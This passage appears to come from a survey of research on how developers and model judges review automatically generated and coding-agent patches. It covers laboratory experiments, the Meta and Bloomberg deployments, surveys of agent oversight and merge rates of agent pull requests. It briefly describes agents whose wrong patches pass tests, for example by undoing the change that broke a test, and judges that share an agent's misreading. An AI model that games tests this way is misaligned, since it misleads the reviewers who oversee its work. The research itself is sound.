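| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5's solutions improved nearly as much when it revised them itself as when Claude did, while Claude's solutions got worse when GPT-5.5 revised them. Claude wrote better solutions to these problems, so the reviewer's ability may have mattered more than its independence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges that its experiment can't separate these two effects either.

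Different models may also share training data, as Wu and colleagues pointed out. Shen and colleagues tested whether Opus could write the official fix for each Django bug from its report, without access to the code. At medium effort, Opus accepted 64% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it could reproduce in full, and 27% for the others. The bugs whose fixes it reproduced may be harder to review, but being able to reproduce a fix evidently didn't make Opus good at rejecting wrong patches.

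In the Test Sequencer case, more checking against the report would not have helped, because the field's name wasn't in the report. Cambronero and colleagues think a little human feedback would probably have been enough for the judge to reject the patch or for the agent to correct it.

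## Experiments on how developers judge generated patches

When an agent and its model judge misread a bug report in the same way, only the human reviewer can catch the mistake. Acceptance rates don't measure how often reviewers catch these mistakes, because nobody knows how many of the accepted patches were wrong. Researchers can measure this in an experiment, because they choose the patches and know which ones are wrong. In the most direct of these experiments, two-thirds of the participants who received a wrong patch that passed the tests submitted a wrong fix.

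### Correct and wrong patches as suggestions

In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) asked 40 people to fix Java bugs. The paper calls them developers, but all were senior undergraduates or graduate students, with a median of six years' programming experience and less than two years of Java. The nine bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in open-source software, and each needed a change in only one place.

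Each participant had up to 30 minutes for each of four bugs, one per condition, in random order. In one condition, they had only the code and its tests. In the other three, they also received a suggested patch. Depending on the condition, this was the project developers' own fix, a correct patch from a repair tool, or a wrong patch from a repair tool. The tools were Recoder, which learns from past fixes; SimFix, which draws on similar code; and TBar, which uses templates.

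Every suggestion passed the project's tests, but the researchers warned participants that this didn't necessarily mean the bug was fixed. They didn't tell participants where a suggestion came from or whether it was right.

| Suggested patch | Correct fix | Passed the tests but wrong | Failed the tests | No fix | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 24.9 min |
| Wrong, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 23.5 min |
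| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19.6 min |
| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 16.6 min |

The last two rows add up to more than 40 each because, for one bug, the tool's correct patch was identical to the developers' fix, and the researchers counted that bug's nine sessions in both rows.

A correct patch from a tool raised the success rate from 38% to 98% and saved about five minutes. The paper's abstract reports a 14,000% gain, but that is the increase in the odds of success after a statistical adjustment, not the increase in the success rate.

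Wrong patches did not save a significant amount of time. They may also have reduced the number of correct fixes, which fell from 15 to 8, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Most clearly, wrong fixes that passed the tests rose from 6 to 27, while sessions that ended without a fix fell from 15 to 3. Many participants who received a wrong patch would probably have given up without it. For a company, a bug that stays open is often better than one that only appears to be fixed, as in the shop example.

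Whether suggestions help overall depends on how many are correct. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, developers would produce more correct fixes with suggestions than without them as long as at least 22% of the suggestions were correct. They would also produce more wrong fixes that pass the tests, unless at least 78% of the suggestions were correct.

Passerine's patches for test-order bugs fall between these thresholds, since only 12 of the 34 bugs with a passing patch had a valid one. The coding agents in the SWE-bench audits would be just above the higher threshold, since roughly 80% to 90% of their passing patches were right. The thresholds are rough because they rest on only about 40 sessions per condition.

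### Doubting a patch and submitting it anyway

Participants often noticed that something was wrong with the incorrect suggestions. They rated the quality of these at an average of 6.1 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for correct suggestions from tools. One participant said a patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease". But doubting a patch didn't show participants how to write a better one, and the tests gave them no reason to keep looking.

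After each task, participants explained what had caused the bug. They failed to show they understood it in 30% of the sessions with a correct suggestion and 75% of those with a wrong one. A correct patch evidently helps developers understand the bug it fixes. When participants didn't understand the bug, they submitted the suggestion about three-quarters of the time, whether it was correct (20 of 27) or wrong (23 of 30). If a company asked reviewers to write down the cause of a bug before approving a patch, it might catch some approvals made without understanding the bug, but the experiment didn't test this.

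Participants with more programming experience were no better at recognising wrong patches, but everyone in the sample was a student, so this is weak evidence about senior engineers. On average, participants rated their likelihood of using such a tool at 9 out of 10, even though most had just submitted a wrong fix with its help.

A 2014 precursor to the study did include 28 engineers, along with 44 students and 23 crowdsourced workers. According to Eladawy and colleagues, 71% of the fixes were correct when participants had a high-quality patch, 48% when they knew only where the bug was, and 33% when they had a low-quality patch. The pattern is the same as in the later study, even though the patches came from GenProg and another early tool and people judged their quality partly by how easy they would be to maintain.

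### Choosing among several patches

Showing developers several patches makes them more likely to see a correct one, but they then have to identify it. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, told two groups of developers which line of a C program was faulty. One group also received five patches for that line. All five passed the tests, but only one was correct. That group produced no more correct fixes than the other and took just as long. Participants spent much of their time working out what the variables in the patches did in the original code. The result weakens the case for Google's option of showing developers four patches for a sanitizer bug.

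Spending more time on a patch doesn't always help developers judge it correctly. *Program Repair: Automated vs. Manual* (2022) compares three repair tools with manual debugging. Participants spent longer on incorrect patches than on correct ones, but the incorrect patches still easily misled them.

Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, asked 72 master's students to review patches for seven security vulnerabilities in Java projects. For each vulnerability, the students saw four or five patches that passed the tests, labelled each one correct, partially correct or wrong, and chose one to adopt.

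Students labelled 67% of the wrong patches as wrong, but also 56% of the correct ones. (The text of the paper gives the first figure as 43%, which doesn't match its table of responses.) The paper concludes that code review is an effective filter, because students recognised wrong patches more easily than correct ones. But a reviewer who rejects most patches will catch many wrong ones without being good at distinguishing them from correct ones.

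For the four vulnerabilities that had at least one correct patch to choose from, students adopted a correct patch 51% of the time, compared with 36% expected from random choice. Most of the students had never looked for vulnerabilities before, so a security engineer would probably do better.

### How labels change decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. It can't fully explain the 27 wrong fixes in the 40-person study, because the participants didn't know that a machine had written the patches. A ready-made patch and a passing test suite seem to be enough to lead some developers to a wrong fix. Other experiments have tested how people judge a patch when they know, or think they know, where it came from.

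In the second half of their experiment, Papotti and colleagues told the students that one of the tools specialised in security and let them reconsider their choices. This was true for one group, but for the other the researchers had put the label on a general-purpose tool. Students in both groups switched to the "security" patches, whether or not those patches were correct. In the group with the true label, students made 36 switches from one wrong patch to another and 17 from a correct patch to a wrong one. The real security tool had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities.

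The researchers call this authority bias. Companies also give their tools reassuring names, and a reviewer who sees "security agent" or "verified fix" beside a patch might likewise check it less carefully.

A label can also put people off. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese et al., November 2026) reports an experiment with 79 master's students from three universities and 14 professionals from three companies. Participants saw four real vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects, each with one patch by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers told them only that both patches compiled and passed the relevant tests.

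Participants rated the two patches, picked the more suitable one and explained why. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch and a language model the other. The researchers said the chosen patch came from a person in half of the cases and from a model in the other half, then let the participant switch. Since the code stayed the same, a difference between the two halves would show the effect of the label.

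| Participants | Switched when told a person wrote their choice | Switched when told a model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6%) | 30 of 158 (19%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| All | 12 of 186 (6%) | 32 of 186 (17%) |

The label had a small effect. Participants kept their choice 83% of the time after learning that a model had written it, and more than 70% of their explanations didn't mention the source. The 14 professionals showed no effect, but the group is too small to rule one out. Some of the switches in both columns may have come from a second look at the code rather than from the label.

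Before participants learned where the patches came from, they tended to choose the one that they thought better preserved the program's existing behaviour and whose fix they understood better. Of their explanations, 45% mentioned security and 36% mentioned how easy the code was to understand. Professionals mentioned security much less often than students (27% against 49%). Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because they knew the patches had passed the tests. If so, telling experienced reviewers that a patch has passed the tests could lead them to check the wrong things.

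The experiment can't show whether correctness affects acceptance, because the researchers had checked all eight patches by hand and judged them adequate. Participants also couldn't run the tests, browse the rest of the code, edit a patch or reject both. The results apply to choosing between two adequate patches, which is much easier than reviewing one patch without knowing whether it is adequate.

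### Expertise and trust in repaired code

Programmers' experience may affect whether they trust a repair more or less when it is labeled as automated. In *Trust in Automated Software Repair* (2019), Ryan, Alarcon and colleagues compared how inexperienced and experienced programmers judged repairs by people and by software. Inexperienced programmers trusted the automated repairs more. Accounts of the experienced group differ. Iannone and colleagues write that experts tended to prefer human repairs, while Papotti and colleagues report that the two groups didn't differ significantly in their intention to trust the repair software after reviewing its work.

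*Would you fix this code for me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gave a clearer result for experienced programmers. Its 51 participants, who knew C and had at least three years' experience, trusted human repairs more than automated ones and were more willing to reuse the human repairs. Comments at the top of the code made no significant difference.

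In both experiments, the effect of the label may be mixed with the effect of the code. Iannone and colleagues used only model-written patches because, as they point out, real human repairs can differ from automated ones in ways unrelated to their source. Their students, most of whom had little professional experience, moved away from the patches attributed to a model. Ryan's inexperienced programmers did the opposite, although opinions of repair software in 2019 may not carry over to language models.

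The two earlier experiments mainly measured trust and willingness to reuse the code, so neither shows that trust was misplaced. If experts distrust all automated repairs, they will reject good patches along with bad ones. A change that raises acceptance helps only if reviewers don't also accept more wrong patches. Iannone and colleagues recommend that repair tools add comments explaining how a patch removes the vulnerability. Reviewers may well like such comments, but a model can generate an equally fluent explanation for a wrong patch. No participant in the experiment by Iannone and colleagues saw a wrong patch, but the researchers suggest a follow-up in which some participants would start from wrong patches that pass the tests.

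### Showing how a patch changes a program's behaviour

Another way to help reviewers is to show them what the patched program does. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents iFix, a tool that runs the failing test on the buggy program and on each candidate patch, then lists the values of the relevant variables side by side and highlights the differences. iFix also groups similar patches so a developer can dismiss a whole group at once.

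Their example is a statistics function that failed on two samples of 1,500 numbers each. It multiplied 1,500 by 1,500 and then by 3,001, which gives about 6.8 billion. The maximum for Java's `int` type is about 2.1 billion, so the result wrapped around to a negative number. The function then took the square root of that number and got an invalid value.

A repair tool had produced 33 patches that passed the tests. Some changed the formula, which happened to satisfy the test but gave the wrong statistics. The correct patch kept the formula and stored the product in a type that can hold larger numbers:

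```java
final int n1n2prod = n1 * n2;      // buggy
final double n1n2prod = n1 * n2;   // correct
final int n1n2prod = 2 * (n1 + n2 + 1);   // passes the test, but wrong
```

In iFix, a developer can see that the value under the square root is negative in the buggy program and positive with each patch. This comparison points to the overflow as the cause and makes it easier to see why changing the formula is wrong.

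Twenty-eight people tried iFix, manual inspection and InPaFer, an earlier tool that filters patches by asking the developer questions:

| iFix compared with | Time | Success rate | Confidence in the final patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual inspection | 36% lower | 40% higher | 50% higher |
| InPaFer | 33% lower | 8% higher | 20% higher |

Participants judged patches more accurately as well as faster, which is better evidence than a rise in acceptance alone. But their confidence rose more than their success did, especially in the comparison with InPaFer, so some may have become surer of patches that were still wrong. Grouping the patches may also have saved some of the time, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the runtime values.

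The tables cover only the run of the failing test, so a patch that goes wrong on some other input may still show normal values. For the shop's null check, however, the failing test would have been enough, because a record of that run could have shown the reviewer that the program never called `charge`.

### Meta's trials on review comments

Meta has tested AI patches on its own engineers during their normal work. When a reviewer asks for a change in a comment, its tool, MetaMateCR, drafts a patch to make it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes two randomised trials that measured how the patches affected review time.

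In the first trial, both the author of the code and the reviewer saw the AI's patch. Reviews took over 5% longer, and Meta found that reviewers were spending the extra time checking the patches. In the second trial, Meta showed the patches to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, and review time no longer rose. Meta then released the tool more widely, and authors applied its best model's patch for about 20% of the comments that called for a change.

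Maddila and colleagues ran these "safety trials" to check for lost time. The outcomes they describe are how long a change spends in review, how long reviewers spend looking at it, and the total time until it is closed. These outcomes can't show whether more wrong patches landed after Meta collapsed the suggestions.

The reviewers' extra work was arguably useful, since the person who wrote a comment can judge well whether a patch addresses it. But much of that work was wasted, because many of the patches they checked would never have been applied. With the new interface, the author decides first, and the reviewer can still examine any edits the author adds to the change. This saves time without losing a check only if reviewers read the AI's edits as carefully in the revised change as they did when Meta showed them separately. To find out whether they do, Meta would have had to compare later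 bugs and reversions between the two groups.

### Reviewing agents' patches every day

The laboratory experiments lasted a few hours at most, and their participants were working on unfamiliar code. A company's reviewers often know the code and can ask colleagues what it should do. They also have to deal with the consequences of a bad approval. This should make them better at catching wrong patches. But some of Meta's engineers also didn't know the code they were asked to review, and they had other work to do.

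Wrong patches were also common in the experiments. In the 40-person study, about one suggestion in three was wrong, and the researchers had warned participants to be careful. If an agent's patches are right 19 times out of 20, its reviewers may go days without seeing a bad one and start to skim. They might also learn the agent's habits, such as undoing the change that broke a test, and spot those mistakes faster than a newcomer would. Sessions of an hour or two are too short to show which effect is stronger.

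Experimenters can also exclude people who aren't paying attention. Iannone and colleagues had permission to use 119 responses and discarded 26 because those participants had failed most of the attention checks, which asked for simple facts such as the name of a new method. This is good practice in research, but a merge gate counts an inattentive reviewer's approval the same as any other reviewer's.

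The patches were also small. Those in the security experiment changed 18 to 83 lines, while a coding agent may edit many files at once. None of these experiments used wrong patches from a 2026 model. Li found that model judges accept more of the wrong patches from stronger agents, and people may too.

A company could measure how well its reviewers catch wrong patches by mixing some known wrong ones into their queue, much as Facebook planted bugs to see whether its tests would catch them. It would have to keep the planted patches from being merged even if someone approved them. It would probably also have to tell reviewers about the practice, which could make them read more carefully.

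## Interviews and surveys on what earns developers' trust

Reviewers can catch a wrong patch only if they open it, and developers leave many machine-written patches unread. Researchers have asked developers what makes them read, use or ignore these patches. The most detailed answers come from Bloomberg, the financial data company, where developers talked less about whether patches were correct than about when they arrived and who had to deal with them. These answers help explain low acceptance rates, but they can't establish whether the patches developers trust are correct.

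### Fixie's builders and users

Bloomberg's developers kept fixing the same small faults by hand, so a team there built Fixie, a prototype that offers fixes as pull requests. Some fixes come from standard tools, and Bloomberg's developers write others, for example to replace an outdated component across many codebases. Fixie also learns patterns from past edits, much as Getafix does, but ranks them by how often they have produced a correct fix.

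*Towards Developer-Centered Automatic Program Repair* (Winter, Nowack and colleagues, 2022) reports on six focus groups with 17 people. Three had built Fixie, three had supplied fixes for it, two were security experts and nine belonged to teams that used it.

The builders started with the technical problems and gradually turned to how changes were presented. One thought that how and when a change appears might matter even more than whether it is correct. Their best evidence was a one-day event at which teams competed to review Fixie's pull requests for a migration. Developers accepted 61 of 127 (48%), compared with about 10% in general. These developers had set aside the day and already wanted the migration, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from timing. A contest may also encourage people to approve changes quickly.

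Fixie's pull requests compete for developers' attention with everything else they have to review. Users suggested tying them to an existing routine, such as a weekly build, and limiting how many could pile up. One wanted a single message a week. Users disagreed about who should receive the pull requests. Some suggested the last person to change the code, others the team lead, and one suggested whoever most wanted the fix, but asked how Fixie would find that person.

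The size and clarity of pull requests mattered too. One user wanted to be able to read a pull request in five minutes, and another wanted each to do only one thing. A third had ignored some of Fixie's pull requests because they didn't understand them and had nobody to ask, as they would have with a colleague's pull request.

Users were willing to accept unfinished fixes. One had to point a generated file at the right library, and another said that a fix that did 90% of the job would still be good progress. This makes sense for a migration, where the developer knows what the finished code should look like. Accepting an unfinished fix is riskier when the bug is unfamiliar. In the 40-person experiment, students submitted wrong patches even though they had doubts about them.

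Fixie's builders wanted to put developers "in the driving seat", but users seemed to care more about being able to refuse a fix than about starting one. When the researchers showed users a dashboard for applying a fix across many codebases, one user asked why Fixie couldn't find the right places automatically. Another asked for a "try" button to preview the result before creating any pull requests.

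Opinions differed on merging fixes automatically. One user ruled it out, while another would consider it for code with very good tests. A security expert would first want 99% of fixes approved "without hesitation" for six to eight months. But reviewers who had stopped reading the fixes would also approve them without hesitation, so this condition works only if the company checks that reviewers are still reading them.

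Several participants advised starting with small fixes to build confidence. Winter and colleagues recommend moving on to more complex fixes as acceptance allows, and adapting the tool to each developer's tolerance for risk. But success with simple fixes is weak evidence that harder ones will succeed. At WhatsApp, acceptance ranged from 9% to 100% depending on the kind of lint warning, so a company would need to track acceptance separately for each kind of fix before expanding.

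### B-Assist's suggestions in code review

Another Bloomberg tool opened pull requests to remove old feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Developers accepted only 5–8% of these pull requests in everyday work. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (Williams, Mechtaev and colleagues, 2023) calls them "blind pull requests" because the tool opened them without regard to what anyone was working on. The paper's own tool, B-Assist, comments on changes that developers are already making, an idea taken from the Fixie focus groups.

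When a developer opens a pull request, Bloomberg's build system runs several analysis and repair tools, including Fixie. B-Assist collects their patches and keeps those that affect lines the developer changed or nearby lines. It posts each patch as a GitHub suggested change, which shows the replacement code in a review comment. The developer can add it to the pull request or dismiss it with a click. Developers therefore see patches for code they are working on at a time when they expect comments, and the people already reviewing that code see the patches too.

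This design can also leave out part of a fix. A GitHub suggestion can replace only consecutive lines, so if a repair tool splits a fix into several patches, B-Assist may show one and drop the others. A developer could then unknowingly accept an incomplete fix.

Before building B-Assist, the team surveyed 34 Bloomberg employees, and 97% thought it would be useful. The paper says most preferred suggestions within an existing pull request, but the figure in the survey results is 36%. Another 31% had no preference, 17% preferred suggestions in their code editor, and 12% preferred new pull requests. For a change of about 100 lines, nearly two-thirds said they would review up to five or up to ten suggestions.

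The team then demonstrated a prototype to 25 engineers and managers. The participants most wanted help with missing or unused imports, followed by null dereferences and formatting, though they didn't want to apply formatting changes one by one. They wanted B-Assist to show the reason for each change and the tool that produced it, partly so they could run that tool themselves. Some wanted to filter suggestions by severity or choose which tools to use. The team added reasons and sources, but the underlying tools provided little explanation.

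Finally, 11 engineers looked at ten suggestions and said what they would do with each. Williams, Callan and colleagues (2024), in slides for a talk about B-Assist, break down the answers by type:

| Type of suggestion | Examples | Would accept, as it was or edited | Would fix it their own way | Would reject or ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and good practice | 6 | 57.6% | 33.3% | 9.1% |
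| Formatting | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Dependencies, such as missing imports | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 10 | 74.6% | 20.0% | 5.4% |

The 74.6% acceptance rate comes from a set of examples rather than everyday use, and it depends heavily on the mix of examples. The researchers themselves introduced the faults behind all four formatting and dependency suggestions. The rate was 58% for the three faults that already existed in Bloomberg's code. Engineers also found some suggestions useful but wouldn't accept them. All 11 rated a suggestion to remove unused code at least four out of five for usefulness, but eight would have made the change their own way.

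Bloomberg made B-Assist available to all its engineering teams in October 2023, and eight adopted it in the first week. The 2024 slides list an evaluation of everyday use as future work. Without one, it isn't clear how much B-Assist improved on the 5–8% for blind pull requests.

One engineer said an incorrect suggestion was "no big deal" because he could fix the code himself. Williams and colleagues likewise argue that a wrong fix can still draw attention to a real problem. That is true if the developer notices the fix is wrong, which is fairly easy with formatting but much harder with a null check. Another engineer thought B-Assist should use the type of issue and its confidence in the fix to decide whether to show it, which would be a form of abstention.

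Bloomberg has since tried language-model agents. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) cites a paper on Pomona, a system for improving code through "small, agentic pull requests".

### What 103 practitioners asked of repair tools

*Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 103 software practitioners from many companies. Of these, 72% were willing to review machine-written patches. When asked how many, 72% said no more than five, and another 22% would read up to ten. Most (63%) would wait no more than an hour for patches, and most of those preferred half an hour or less.

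Tests were the evidence developers valued most. 93% said they would trust a patch more if the tool used additional test cases when producing it, compared with 70% for logical constraints (rules that the code must satisfy) and 68% for assertions. Three-quarters said it would help to know how much of the code the tests had run, although that figure wouldn't have exposed the shop's null check.

Respondents rarely brought up explanations themselves. When the researchers asked what other evidence they wanted with a patch, 10 of the 103 mentioned a summary of the fix and 78 suggested nothing. At Bloomberg, some of the people who asked for explanations had received pull requests they didn't understand. Developers may not know what they need from a repair tool until they have used one.

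Noller and colleagues then tested five repair tools on 60 bugs from open-source C programs, using the limits that respondents had given. Each tool had one hour, and a correct patch counted only if it was among the first ten. The table shows for how many bugs each tool succeeded:

| Tool | Finding the faulty line itself: passing patch | Finding the faulty line itself: correct patch | Given the faulty line: passing patch | Given the faulty line: correct patch |
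|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Prophet | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Angelix | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Fix2Fit | 14 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| CPR | Not possible | Not possible | 13 | 8 |

The best result was only 8 correct fixes for 60 bugs, and CPR needed a person to supply both the faulty line and a logical constraint. Most respondents wanted little interaction with a tool after giving it the initial information, though 59% said they could provide such constraints. The researchers used the tools' default settings, as a newcomer would, and expert users might have got better results. Earlier evaluations had also allowed 10 to 24 hours per bug.

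Newer tools are much faster, but respondents may have overestimated how long they would wait. Google's FlowAgent usually takes only minutes, but many of its fixes arrived after developers had edited the code.

### Supervising coding agents

Working with a coding agent usually takes more interaction than the 2021 respondents wanted. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Many wrote instructions and set limits before starting the agent, then worked out a plan with it and divided the job into small tasks. This took time, but it made the code easier to review. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because the tasks were short.

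Some interviewees read every line afterwards, but others described shortcuts. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, or skimmed its summary. One had delivered a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, but two agents can make the same mistake, as Google's agent and judge did in the Test Sequencer case.

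Revisions added to developers' work because, when the agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed something else. This may explain why some would rather check the test results.

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use agents in late 2025. The nine working in their own field carefully reviewed every change. The other four had unfamiliar tasks. One wrote the code himself and had the agent explain the codebase. The other three let the agent write the code and checked its decisions and the program's output, but didn't necessarily read the code. They may have had little choice, but checking output can miss the same mistakes as a weak test. The developers knew that researchers were watching, so they may have been more careful than usual.

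A larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), asked 203 agent users about the code they review and the actions they approve, such as running a command or reading a file. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents. This difference could easily be due to chance.

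Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among respondents aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they might need to do because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be reasonable, and the researchers didn't ask how many of these approvals caused harm.

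The survey also asked what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted limits on what it could do, and 19% wanted to be able to undo its mistakes. But only a fifth of all respondents kept or checked logs of their agents' actions.

Developers don't necessarily want to approve each step a coding agent takes. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes adjustable oversight for these agents, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. The respondents' most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

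### Which wishes have lasted

Developers still want small changes, good tests, reasons for a change and the final say. They are less concerned about waiting for a fix or choosing among several patches. Many now accept long exchanges with an agent before it writes code. They also ask for limits on its actions, which mattered little when a tool could only propose a patch. The surveys covered different people and different tools, so they can't show that any individual developer's views changed.

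Few of these wishes have had a proper test of whether they lead to better decisions:

| Practice | What developers said | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Offer fixes for code the developer is working on | Fixie's builders and B-Assist's users favoured this | Facebook's engineers fixed about 70% of one set of warnings shown during a change, but none from a separate list |
| Keep changes small | Fixie's users asked for this; 55% of agent users found large changes hard to review | No trial has compared one large change with the same change in small parts |
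| Provide tests | 93% of the 2021 respondents said extra tests would increase their trust | Students who received wrong patches that passed the tests submitted 27 wrong fixes in 40 sessions |
| Explain the change and name its source | Users of both Bloomberg tools asked for explanations, and B-Assist's users for the source | A false "security" label led students to switch patches; the effect of written explanations on catching errors is untested |
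| Let a person decide | Many of Fixie's users wanted this, though some would allow automatic merging in certain cases | Half of agent users admitted approving code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long |
| Start with simple fixes | Fixie's users recommended this | ByteDance and Meta expanded in stages, but neither had a comparison group |
| Let users change the settings | Fixie's builders proposed this, and B-Assist's users asked for it | Untested |

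Since a model's explanation can be wrong too, *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) proposes a partial check. The check rewrites the buggy program, for instance into a version that behaves the same, and prompts the model to explain how to fix the new version. It then has the same model check whether that explanation also applies to the original program. A contradiction suggests the model's explanation is wrong. But the check would miss an error if the model makes the same mistake on both versions.

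Researchers also disagree about who should control the settings. Winter and colleagues recommend adapting repair tools to each developer's tolerance for risk. The 2026 survey of agent users found that autonomy depended far more on the developer than on the type of work, and its researchers concluded that teams should agree on permissions. Individual settings seem reasonable for how often a tool sends messages, but less so for permission to delete data or change a live system, where a mistake affects people who didn't choose the setting.

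### Who was asked

The Bloomberg studies involved small groups at one company. Two of the researchers who ran the focus groups were working closely with Fixie's team, which may have made users less willing to criticise the tool. B-Assist's researchers were evaluating their own tool, and the 25 people at the demonstrations came mainly from teams using C++.

Only 15% of the practitioners in the 2021 survey were familiar with program repair, so most were predicting how they would react to a tool they had never used. Although the researchers provided a description and a video, many of the people who answered through Amazon's crowdsourcing site thought "APR" meant "annual percentage rate", and the researchers kept only 34 of the 134 responses from that site.

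The agent studies mostly reached people who already liked or regularly used agents. Of the 17 interviewees in the oversight study, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Huang and colleagues surveyed 99 users of AI-related projects on GitHub, 97 of them men. The 2026 survey received 583 submissions. The researchers removed duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and other doubtful entries, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be", which left 203.

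That survey did not include developers who had tried agents and given up on them, though they could probably say the most about how a tool loses trust. Few of these studies sought out the people who deal with a bad patch after it is merged, such as on-call engineers. The two security experts in Bloomberg's focus groups came closest to that role, and they mainly feared that a fix would make the code less secure.

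## Records of bots and coding agents in public repositories

Surveys rarely reach the people who deal with a bad patch after it is merged, but public repositories record what happens then. On GitHub, anyone can see who merged a change, what reviewers wrote about it, and whether somebody later rewrote or reverted it. Researchers can also compare agents' changes with people's, which few companies have done. But the records omit much of what happened before each merge, so a merge in a public repository is weaker evidence than one in a company.

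### Repairnator

Repairnator was a research bot that ran in 2017 and 2018. Many open-source projects then used a service called Travis, which compiled the code and ran the tests after each change. Repairnator watched for Java builds with failing tests, tried to reproduce each failure, and ran several academic repair tools on it. One of these tools built on GenProg's algorithm, and another handled only null-pointer errors. A team member then reviewed each patch and sent it to the project if it looked like something a person would write (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019, *Repairnator patches programs automatically*).

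The first results were poor. *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli and Seinturier, 2018) reports that the bot studied 11,523 test failures in 1,609 projects and generated patches for 15 bugs. *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the 15 was usable, because the patches either came after the developer's own fix or passed the tests by coincidence.

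In the first half of 2018, Repairnator processed 6,173 failures and drafted 102 patches. The team proposed 12 of them, and developers merged 5. That is 42% of the patches proposed, 5% of those drafted and less than 0.1% of the failures. Some owners never answered, and others asked for further changes, which Repairnator couldn't make.

The first merged patch came about an hour and 40 minutes after the build failed. The developer wrote, "Weird, I thought I already fixed this." At Google, even FlowAgent's much faster fixes often came too late. Another merged patch, for a project called Ditto, wrapped the crashing call in a condition, much like the shop's null check.

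The team submitted the patches from an account with a profile picture and the name of an invented junior engineer, Luc Esape. They wanted reviewers to judge the patches on their merits, and cited research showing that developers accept contributions from bots less readily than identical ones from people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a later count in which projects merged 37% of bots' pull requests and 73% of people's. Those changes weren't identical, so prejudice may explain only part of the gap.

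The team has since disclosed the bot's identity on each pull request. The disguise made the comparison fairer, but the reviewers hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. It also caused a problem when Ditto's developers asked the patch's author to sign a contributor agreement, which a bot can't do. Monperrus and colleagues then asked who owns the bot's patches and who is responsible for them.

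### Merge rates by agent and by task

Most research on agents' pull requests uses a dataset called AIDev. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) report in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that it contains 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It includes detailed records for 33,596 of these, all from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. They date from December 2024 to July 2025, when agents were much weaker than today's.

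*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by coding agents and found that projects merged 71% of them. The rate was 84% for documentation, 79% for changes to automated checks and 74% for build settings, but only 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. A maintainer can usually judge documentation by reading it, whereas a bug fix may pass the tests and still be wrong.

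Codex opened 65% of these pull requests and had a high merge rate on nearly every task, so it dominates the pooled figures. But documentation changes merged more often than bug fixes for all five agents, by 6 (Cursor) to 28 (Devin) percentage points. The result for build settings is less certain, because Cursor's build changes merged less often than its bug fixes and Claude Code's rate is based on eight pull requests.

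The ranking of the agents is less stable. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 closed agent pull requests from popular Python projects, up to November 2025:

| Agent | Merged, of 33,596 pull requests (Ehsani and colleagues) | Merged, of 9,428 closed pull requests in Python projects (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
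|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 90% |
| Cursor | 65% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 76% |
| Devin | 54% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 69% |

Only Codex has the same rank across the columns. Copilot's rate differs partly because the first column counts open pull requests as unmerged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that 6.9% of the 33,596 pull requests were still open, with a notably higher share for Copilot.

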